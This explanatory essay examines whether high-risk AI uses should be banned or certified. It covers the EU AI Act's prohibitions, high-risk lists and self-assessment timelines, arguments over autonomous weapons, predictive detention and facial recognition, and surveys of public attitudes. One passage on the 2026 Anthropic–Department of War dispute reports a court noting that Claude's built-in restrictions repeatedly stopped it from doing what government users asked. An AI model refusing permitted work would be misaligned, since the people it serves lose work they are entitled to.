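# Whether high-risk AI applications should be deployed at all, and what certification can and cannot guarantee

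## High-risk uses, certificates and bans

A high-risk use of artificial intelligence (AI) is one in which errors or abuse can seriously harm people's safety, liberty, livelihood or rights. Sorting job applications, identifying faces in a street and guiding a surgical robot can all be high-risk uses. Legislators mainly respond by banning some of these uses and permitting others on condition that somebody checks the system against written requirements. The people who build and study such systems disagree about which uses to ban, which to permit, and how much a check can establish.

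Suppose a city receives more applications for welfare benefits than its caseworkers can examine closely. A company offers it a model trained on past cases. The model uses an applicant's age, household, income and earlier dealings with the city to score how likely it is that something in the application is false. Caseworkers then investigate the people with high scores. If an honest applicant's score is wrongly high, they may wait weeks for rent money while an investigator goes through their bank statements. If the city turns the model down, its caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate, and they will sometimes choose wrongly too.

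The city can respond in three ways. First, it can forbid the use on the ground that a public authority should not treat people in need as suspects because they resemble other people in a database. This objection is categorical, meaning it would hold even if the system worked perfectly. Second, the city can refuse the model until its makers prove that it works and does not cause the feared harm. This objection is presumptive, meaning it lapses once they provide that proof. Amsterdam came close to this position when it tested a fraud model on welfare applicants and then dropped it. Third, the city can use the model under conditions, such as letting a caseworker overrule the score and regularly counting wrongly accused applicants, and stop if the results are bad.

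Someone who would refuse the model for now and someone who would allow it under conditions may ask the company for the same tests. They disagree about what should happen while the results are missing or unclear. Refusing the model leaves people without its help if it turns out to be good, while allowing it under conditions means that some people are misjudged if it turns out to be bad. Better evidence can narrow that disagreement, but it won't persuade someone who would forbid the use altogether.

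### Assurance, audits, certificates and explanations

Assurance is all the work of gathering evidence and making the argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the welfare model, it might include measuring error rates on old cases, comparing them between groups of applicants, watching how caseworkers react to the scores, and planning how to detect problems after launch. Engineers in some safety-critical industries present this work as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

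An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Auditors can be employees or outsiders, and they may report their findings without approving or rejecting anything. Certification, by contrast, is a formal statement, by a third party or the maker, that a system or organisation meets a written set of requirements.

Conformity assessment is the European Union's procedure for checking that a product meets legal requirements. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in one section of the Act (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*). Depending on the product, either the maker or an approved outside organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, carries out the assessment.

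An explanation describes how a system works or why it produced a particular output, for example that an applicant scored high because their declared income fell sharply in March. It may help the applicant contest the decision, but it is not by itself evidence that the score was right, since a company can clearly explain a poor model.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate states only that a particular system met a set of requirements on a given date. Certificates from notified bodies under the AI Act expire. *Article 44*, as published by the European Commission, limits them to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and holders can renew them after a fresh assessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider (the Act's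 word for the maker) fixes the problem by a deadline.

Such a statement does not cover whether the system's purpose is legitimate. An assessor of the welfare model examines its data, documentation and error rates, so a well-built system could pass every test even if it served an unjust practice. Whether a city should rank its poorest residents by suspicion is a political and moral question that cannot be settled by measuring the model.

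The assessor also takes the requirements as given. If they call only for similar error rates among men and women, a model that does badly with recent immigrants can still pass, and its certificate would be accurate but of no use to those immigrants. Whom a certificate protects therefore depends largely on who wrote the requirements and whose harms they had in mind.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to obtain a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A system can also go wrong while its code stays the same. If a recession brings in thousands of self-employed applicants of a kind that hardly appears in the old case files, the model will process data unlike the data used to build and test it. Engineers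 call this distribution shift. It does not trigger a new assessment because nobody has modified the system, so the city will learn of the problem only if someone monitors the results.

All of this supposes that the certifier did the work properly, which certifying bodies in other industries have sometimes failed to do.

Certifiers have to consider what an AI system will be used for, even if their forms leave this out. At least one published certification catalogue has its own "unacceptable" class, so anyone who applies it must decide whether a use is admissible before testing makes sense. In the EU, the legislature has already made that decision for a number of uses.

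### Bans and high-risk lists in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and combines the two classic answers to risky uses, bans and conditional permission. Article 5 prohibits a small number of practices. A much larger group of systems counts as high-risk, and providers may sell these systems if they meet a set of requirements. Most other systems face few duties or none.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, counts nine prohibited practices:

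- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces
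- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans carry conditions and exceptions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth. It inserts the ban as two separate points, one for intimate material and one for child abuse material, so the legal text lists ten.

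A provider breaks this newest ban by selling a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. A provider can also break it with a general image generator, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it without significant technical changes and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. Whether a general-purpose generator is lawful therefore depends on evidence about how well its safeguards work, which is the same sort of evidence a certifier would ask for. People who use such systems break the ban only if they use them for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

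A system can become high-risk by two routes, which the German regulator describes in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. One runs through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices, and an AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product already needs an outside assessment. The other route runs through Annex III, a list of eight sensitive areas:

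1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area the annex names particular purposes, and only systems for those purposes are high-risk.

Welfare scoring belongs to the fifth area, which covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that predicts the likelihood of fraud or long-term dependency from demographic, behavioural and financial data. The Commission classes this system as high-risk unless it is social scoring, which Article 5 prohibits. Under the Act, social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits and then treating them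 badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. A city could therefore turn a permitted benefit score into a prohibited one by changing the data it uses and what it does with the result.

A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human makes the final decision. In another of the European Commission's examples, software flags suspicious applications and a caseworker then decides whether there is fraud. The software is still high-risk, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. Software that only decides which caseworker gets a file falls outside the category. Tools that translate an application or summarise a medical report fall inside it but are exempt because their task is narrow, provided the caseworker checks the material before deciding. The test is how much the output influences the decision. In May 2026 the Commission published its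 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help providers and authorities with close cases.

Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, keep logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and give instructions to the organisations that will use it. They must also have a quality management system, monitor the product once it is in use, and report serious incidents. Public authorities that use such a system must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no maximum error rate for a welfare model.

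### Who assesses conformity

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance. The European Commission's text of Article 43 assigns areas two to eight to "internal control", a procedure that involves no notified body. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and monitoring plan agree with that documentation. A city that builds its own welfare model and puts it into service is the provider, so it would assess itself.

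Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that the EU has officially recognised) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the public body that supervises the market acts as the notified body. AI in regulated products follows the procedure set by the law for that product, which in many cases requires an outside assessor.

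The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough competent notified bodies. It has not used this power, and the European Union's amending regulation of 2026 notes that biometrics is currently the only Annex III area in its list of codes for notified bodies. The four-year certificate therefore does not apply to a welfare-scoring system, and the city instead receives the supplier's own declaration that the system conforms.

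### The law in December 2026

The prohibitions arrived well before the requirements for high-risk systems, and in 2026 legislators widened the gap.

| Date of application | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
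| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

Machinery is now partly outside this scheme. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the text on 8 July, and it was published in the Journal on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the press release on the vote, gives the result as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),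 a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, instead gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which looks like a slip of one month.

Legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were both late. The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, each provider has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate, and the regulator may disagree.

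The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's researchers, only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development. The published standard concerns the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. It covers how a company runs its processes and sets no limit on how often a welfare model, for example, may be wrong. If the high-risk rules applied today, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body, or the market supervisor acting as one, because the standards that would allow providers to assess themselves are not yet complete.

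In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators should have revised the demands instead of postponing them. The amendment's preamble gives a milder explanation, that the rules are sound but the arrangements supporting them need more time. On either account, a listed system can be used during the postponement without having passed the conformity assessment that the Act prescribes.

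For public authorities the interval can be longer than the table suggests. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in service on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A city that starts scoring welfare applicants next year and doesn't change the design must obey data protection and discrimination law from the first day, but has until August 2030 to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

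## The case for ruling out some uses however well they work

People who oppose an AI system usually object to several things at once. They may complain that a welfare model makes mistakes, that it misjudges immigrants more often than others, that nobody can explain its scores, and that a city should not rank its residents by suspicion at all. Only the last objection is categorical, meaning it would remain even if the system were accurate, unbiased and fully explained. The others are about performance, and better engineering could in principle answer them. The EU's legislators accepted some categorical objections when they wrote the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act.

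Philosophers and legal scholars have offered four main arguments that they think pass this test. Two concern autonomous weapons, one concerns the power to convict and detain, and one concerns face recognition.

### Killing without human judgement

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that using one wrongs the person it kills, even if that person was a lawful target. In his view, others may override a person's right to life only on certain grounds, for instance that the person is an enemy fighter and that killing them is necessary and proportionate. Deciding whether those grounds hold in a particular case takes judgement, and the person about to die has a claim to have somebody make that judgement, whereas a machine only matches sensor readings to a description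 of a target. He concludes that states and soldiers have a duty never to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that this use is legitimate.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a human being should make the decision to kill and carry the weight of each death. He argued that a machine cannot do this because it is neither moral nor mortal.

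One objection to autonomous weapons applies however well they work. Even if a weapon never hit a civilian and logged a clear reason for every shot, it would kill people without anyone having considered whether to kill them.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, which robots don't feel. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about 10% reported having mistreated them. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the orders in force, and blocks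 any that violate them. He expected such machines to obey the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly.

If Arkin is right, more people will die under a ban. Suppose soldiers clearing a village would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill four. Six people then have a strong complaint against anyone who insists on sending soldiers. Asaro's side can answer that some means are wrong even when they save lives, which is why armies may not torture prisoners for information. However, torture plainly wrongs the prisoner, whereas the enemy fighter in this example may lawfully be killed either way, and would probably not much care whether a soldier or a machine did it. The comparison therefore works only if death by machine is a separate wrong, which Asaro's side still has to prove. But Arkin's claim depends on evidence that nobody had when he made it. In 2013 he supported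 a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet his standard, which is a presumptive position.

Another reply is that the principle forbids too much. An artillery crew that shells a grid reference 20 kilometres away makes no judgement about the individuals there. Ships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and some missiles find their own target after launch. If every victim has a claim to individual consideration, much of ordinary warfare violates that claim. Asaro's side could say that a commander's judgement about the attack as a whole is enough, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a particular stretch of road for ten minutes makes that kind of judgement too. The cases then differ only in how large an area and how long a time a single human decision covers.

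Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who favours a ban, conceded part of this in *Robots and Respect* (2016). Sparrow thought the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, whether its use disrespects the enemy depends on what people count as respect, which is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow thought the remaining argument still justified a prohibition, but it makes the wrong depend partly on public attitudes.

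### Nobody to hold responsible

Sparrow's earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), makes a different argument. It starts from the just war principle that armies may fight only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that learns from experience, chooses its own targets, and bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. He then considers three candidates for blame.

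- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Besides, a machine that learns will do things they neither intended nor could foresee, and blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer ordered the weapon into action but did not choose this target. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less control the officer has, and the less fair it is to punish them for its choice.
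- The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

Since none of them can fairly take the blame, Sparrow concludes that deploying the weapon is wrong. He compares it to using child soldiers, who also act beyond their commanders' full control and aren't fully responsible for what they do. Writers on the subject call this problem a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

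This argument does less well on the test. A perfect weapon would never commit an atrocity, so there would never be a gap in responsibility for one. The argument is therefore an objection only to autonomous weapons that can go wrong. Every real weapon can, so this limit makes little difference to an army today, but it does mean that the objection weakens as errors become rarer.

Human institutions have the same problem. When a large organisation causes a death, dozens of people may each have contributed a little, and investigators often find nobody who deserves serious punishment. Missiles also malfunction, and most people regard the resulting deaths as accidents for which an army should pay compensation. Armies could close part of this gap in responsibility by agreeing in advance to hold whoever deploys an autonomous weapon responsible for what it does, much as the law in many places makes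 owners pay for damage done by their dogs. Officers who accept that rule before taking command would have little reason to call it unfair. The rule works well for compensation but less well for war crimes, because courts normally convict people only for what they intended or recklessly risked, and an officer who took every reasonable precaution did neither. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose behaviour their commanders cannot predict, and much weaker against a weapon that does one well-understood thing in a confined area.

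### Convicting and detaining people

A related objection applies to courts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, those who pass judgement should be open to judgement themselves. Jurors and judges live under the same criminal law as the defendant, and they decide knowing that they could one day be on trial. A machine can never be tried or imprisoned, so its verdict lacks the legitimacy that comes from this shared position, even if a good jury would have reached the same verdict. The objection passes the test because it doesn't depend on the machine making errors.

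In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, examined four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and found that none of them justifies one. The grounds were that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machine decisions are not individual enough, and that automation harms people other than the one being judged. Machines are sometimes more accurate than people, and human decision-makers also generalise from past cases and often give poor reasons or none. Huq proposed instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would let a person challenge a badly built or discriminatory system in court.

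Juries in English and American criminal trials illustrate Huq's point, because they do not explain their verdicts. Anyone who rejects a machine's verdict because it comes without reasons should be uneasy about juries too. The role-reversal argument avoids this difficulty but has another. A well-paid judge with a house is unlikely to be arrested for sleeping in a doorway, so judge and defendant could often trade places only in theory.

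The principle also needs a limit, because few people think they have been wronged when a camera measures their speed and a computer issues the fine. Its defenders can confine it to guilt and imprisonment on the ground that these carry the state's condemnation. But that leaves out a welfare applicant who may lose a month's rent to a mistaken fraud score without being condemned. Some people will therefore find the limit arbitrary, while others will see it as an advantage because hardly anyone would accept a principle that forbade every automated decision.

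In *A Unified Theory of Detention* (2011), the philosopher and legal scholar Alec Walen made a stronger argument against detaining people who have not yet done anything. He argued that the state must presume that people who can govern their own conduct will obey the law. It may threaten them with punishment and station police nearby, but it may not lock them up because of what they will probably do. It may detain people on a prediction only if they cannot control themselves because of severe mental illness, or if they have forfeited the presumption by committing a serious crime. Detaining anyone else this way treats them as if they could not still decide not to offend.

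A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of offending do offend. A court that detains 100 such people locks up about 40 who would not have offended, and it cannot tell which 40. Better data might sharpen the scores, but even a perfectly calibrated score is still only a probability. Walen's objection also applies to the other 60, who have done nothing when they are detained and could still change their minds.

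Judges already detain people because of what they might do, so Walen's argument applies to preventive detention by any method. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that lets judges detain arrested people before trial if no conditions of release would keep others safe. The court classed this as regulation, not punishment. Judges make such predictions from experience and intuition, and a model trained on past cases may predict more accurately. Someone who accepts Walen's argument should want to limit what judges do as well. Banning only the software would leave defendants facing the same kind of detention, decided by less consistent guesses. Critics of predictive optimization, the wider practice of basing decisions about people on predictions of their futures, rely mostly on evidence that such systems perform badly, so evidence that a system performs well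 could rebut their case.

### Face recognition and the power of the state

The arguments so far concern a wrong to one person. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger were more concerned with what a technology does to a whole society. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), they called for a complete ban on facial recognition.

Hartzog and Selinger start from the idea that people in public places are normally obscure. Strangers see them, but finding out who they are and where else they have been takes so much work that the police do it only when they have a reason. Face recognition removes that work. People can avoid being tracked through their phones by leaving them at home, but they can hardly change or hide their faces. Governments already hold named photographs of most adults in passport and driving-licence files, and the cameras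 are already in the streets. A state that connects them can identify everyone at a protest, a clinic or a mosque. People who know this will avoid such places even if the state never acts on the information. Hartzog and Selinger doubted that rules on permitted uses would hold, because once the system exists, each new use looks like a small and sensible extension of the last one. Several American cities have since banned their own agencies from using the technology.

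The argument against using facial recognition to control people gets stronger as the technology becomes more accurate. A system that never misidentifies a face is a much better instrument of control than one that gets every tenth face wrong. On this view, certifiers who push the maker towards higher accuracy would make the problem worse.

But the test assumes that the system works perfectly, not that the police use it properly. If police could search the cameras only with a judge's warrant and only for serious crimes, and everyone followed that rule, most of the feared harm would not occur. The argument therefore depends on the prediction that such limits will erode. Citizens of a country with strong courts may reasonably doubt this prediction. Hartzog and Selinger can answer that testing it is dangerous, because a government that has abused the system for a few years may be hard to vote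 out.

Critics also say that the argument would rule out phones, bank cards and number-plate cameras, which reveal people's movements too. Hartzog and Selinger's points about faces partly answer this, because people can pay in cash or switch off a phone but can't easily hide their face. This answer is stronger against live identification of everyone in a crowd than against a detective comparing one photograph of a suspected kidnapper with a file of convicted offenders. A complete ban rules out both uses, and the parents of a kidnapped child would have reason to object.

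### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. At a week-long meeting in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The talks ended early on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but the text does not settle whether they will be legally binding.

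António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations before the meeting but failed to get them. The members decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. The outcome is therefore poor evidence about the moral arguments. The states that build these weapons mostly want to develop them without restrictions, and they did not need to refute Asaro or Sparrow to keep doing so. Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, where opponents would have no veto but would probably not sign the resulting agreement.

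Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons object both in principle and on practical grounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. Better engineering could resolve the objection about unpredictability. The proposed ban on targeting people rests largely on ethical concerns about handing over decisions on life and death, so it would also cover a weapon that worked as intended. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an ICRC statement issued during the Geneva talks, urged governments to protect "meaningful human control" over force without further delay. That phrase appeals both to people who want human control because machines fail and to people who think only a human should decide to kill. If the machines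 improve enough, the two groups will no longer want the same treaty.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

A 2026 dispute in the United States concerned the same two uses, weapons and surveillance. Anthropic, an American AI company, had supplied its model Claude to the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Amodei refused on 26 February.

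In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. This is close to Hartzog and Selinger's argument, and both arguments would be stronger if Claude were more capable. This objection covered only domestic surveillance, and he supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

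The reason Amodei gave for the refusal on weapons was that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper safeguards for them do not yet exist. He added that such weapons may one day prove critical for national defence and offered to help the department make the technology more reliable, an offer that someone who agreed with Asaro could not have made. Anthropic's position on weapons is therefore presumptive, unlike its categorical position on domestic surveillance, although press reports and the contract itself presented the two as a pair.

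The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, did not directly answer either argument. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he called "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request and said that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. The department implied that even if a use is wrong, elected officials and the law should settle that, not a supplier. Anthropic responded in a later statement that it had never sought a part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a private company deciding which areas to exclude. At the same time, "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not yet considered a new capability, which was Amodei's complaint about surveillance.

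On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The company went to court. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026) reported that a federal judge ruled in its favour in one case in August. Anthropic lost another case in September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

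The judges held that balancing the competing risks is up to the president and the secretary of war, and did not rule on whether autonomous killing or mass surveillance is wrong. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought a rehearing by the full court likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Whatever the court decides, a supplier's refusal covers only its own product, and the department can still buy another company's model for the same purpose.

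### Who holds categorical objections

Several research teams have tested whether members of the public would still object to an AI system if it worked. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. Friis and Riley's working paper reports that 12% of occupations stay off limits on moral grounds, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

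Most of the resistance they measured was therefore about performance. The 12% also differ from the uses that worry philosophers. People seem to want a human to comfort them or look after their children because they value the relationship, which has little to do with state power or due process. One finding does bear on the welfare model. The researchers list fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is becoming capable but the public finds its use morally objectionable. But they asked about replacing workers, and someone who objects to that might still accept a score that helps a caseworker choose which files to open.

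*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants opposed none of the uses in principle, but most of those who did object said that their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial. A single underlying tendency to see AI in moral terms best explained attitudes to all four uses. A general aversion to AI would produce this pattern, which is a reason to be cautious about reading a philosophical argument into the answers. Asaro's reasons apply to weapons and Hartzog and Selinger's to surveillance, so someone moved by those reasons would object to some uses far more than to others.

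In *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues asked 197 people whether developers should build ten systems, from a recipe adviser to an AI lawyer, and what would change their minds. Participants were more likely to appeal to a rule, for example that a certain task needs a human being, when they rejected a system, and more likely to weigh benefits and drawbacks when they accepted one. It's unclear whether the rule led to the rejection, since people may dislike a system first and then look for a rule against it.

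Opinion on weapons is more specific. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch reported a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, which the polling firm Ipsos carried out in January 2026. Participants rated six military uses on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That last system came bottom in every country. Even so, its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.)

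Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition by asking whether people agreed, for instance, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, with a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where zero means no association. For the fully autonomous system alone, the coefficient was −0.17, while belief that AI benefits society was a far stronger predictor, at 0.74. Some members of the public therefore do hold the categorical objection, and they apply it where philosophers would expect, but it influences people's views much less than their general opinion of the technology does. The autonomous system in the question was defensive, and people might well be more hostile to one that hunts its targets.

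### What public repugnance can justify

Supporters of a ban sometimes cite such surveys as if they settled the matter. The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the classic defence of relying on revulsion in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He argued that deep revulsion can express a moral insight that people cannot put into words. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an unreliable guide for law because societies have often directed it at unpopular groups. Repugnance also fades over time. Many people once found life insurance and lending at interest repugnant, as the economist Alvin Roth pointed out in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007).

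The AI surveys give some support to Nussbaum's suspicion. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues had 589 Americans judge a selection from 100 ways of using or treating AI. Five perceived qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable each one seemed: risk, benefit, dishonesty, reduced accountability and unnaturalness. Reduced accountability is roughly Sparrow's worry, and dishonesty is an ordinary moral fault. Unnaturalness is a poor reason for a ban, since vaccines and spectacles are unnatural too. A legislator would need to know which of these reasons people have for objecting to a use, and a poll that reports only that 60% find it unacceptable doesn't show this.

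Public feeling nevertheless carries weight in some situations. If Sparrow is right that respect for an enemy is partly conventional, then what people regard as degrading helps determine what *is* degrading, much as the meaning of an insult depends on how people understand it. A survey then provides evidence for a premise of the argument. The law of war also gives public feeling a formal role. The Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, places people whom no specific rule covers under the protection of the "dictates of the public conscience", and campaigners against autonomous weapons rely on it. The nine-country survey supports their case only modestly, because most national averages for the autonomous defence system were on the accepting side of the scale.

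Finally, a democratic legislature may refuse to spend public money on something most citizens find repugnant, just as it may refuse to build a monument they dislike. A city council could reject the welfare model on that ground without proving that it wrongs anyone. Public repugnance is a much weaker reason to restrict people's own choices, such as a patient's decision to use an AI therapist when they can't find a human one. Public approval also can't make a use acceptable when the people who approve won't be subject to it. Most residents of a city will never apply for welfare, and a majority of them may be content to have a machine rank those who do.

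## The case for refusing a use until its makers prove it works

A presumptive objection no longer applies once the developer proves the system works, so it is mostly about the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if there is none.

At present, the burden of proof usually falls on the people who object. After a company or public authority launches a system, applicants, journalists or campaigners have to show that it does harm, often without access to the model or its results. A presumptive objector would reverse this, because developers hold the data, can test the system most cheaply and profit if it sells. Medicine already requires a drug company to run trials before it may sell a new drug, even though a drug kept off the market for lack of testing might have cured people.

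Refusing a use until it is proven can harm the people it would have helped. If a fraud model would have spared 500 honest applicants an investigation each year, waiting two years for proof means 1,000 needless investigations. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often such systems turn out to be bad and how much proof the objector demands. An objector who demands certainty is in effect banning the use, since no caseworker or judge could meet that standard either.

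### Systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that people who debate AI policy mostly skip the question of whether a system works at all. People debating fairness ask how much accuracy to give up for it, which assumes that the system is accurate to begin with. A right to learn how to improve one's score is useful only if the score means something. Even critics who warn that a technology is dangerously powerful tend to repeat the vendor's claims about its power.

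Raji and colleagues started from a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Some tasks are impossible. Nobody can read criminality from a face, and nobody can train a model on where crimes really happen, because police records show only the crimes that people report or the police look for.
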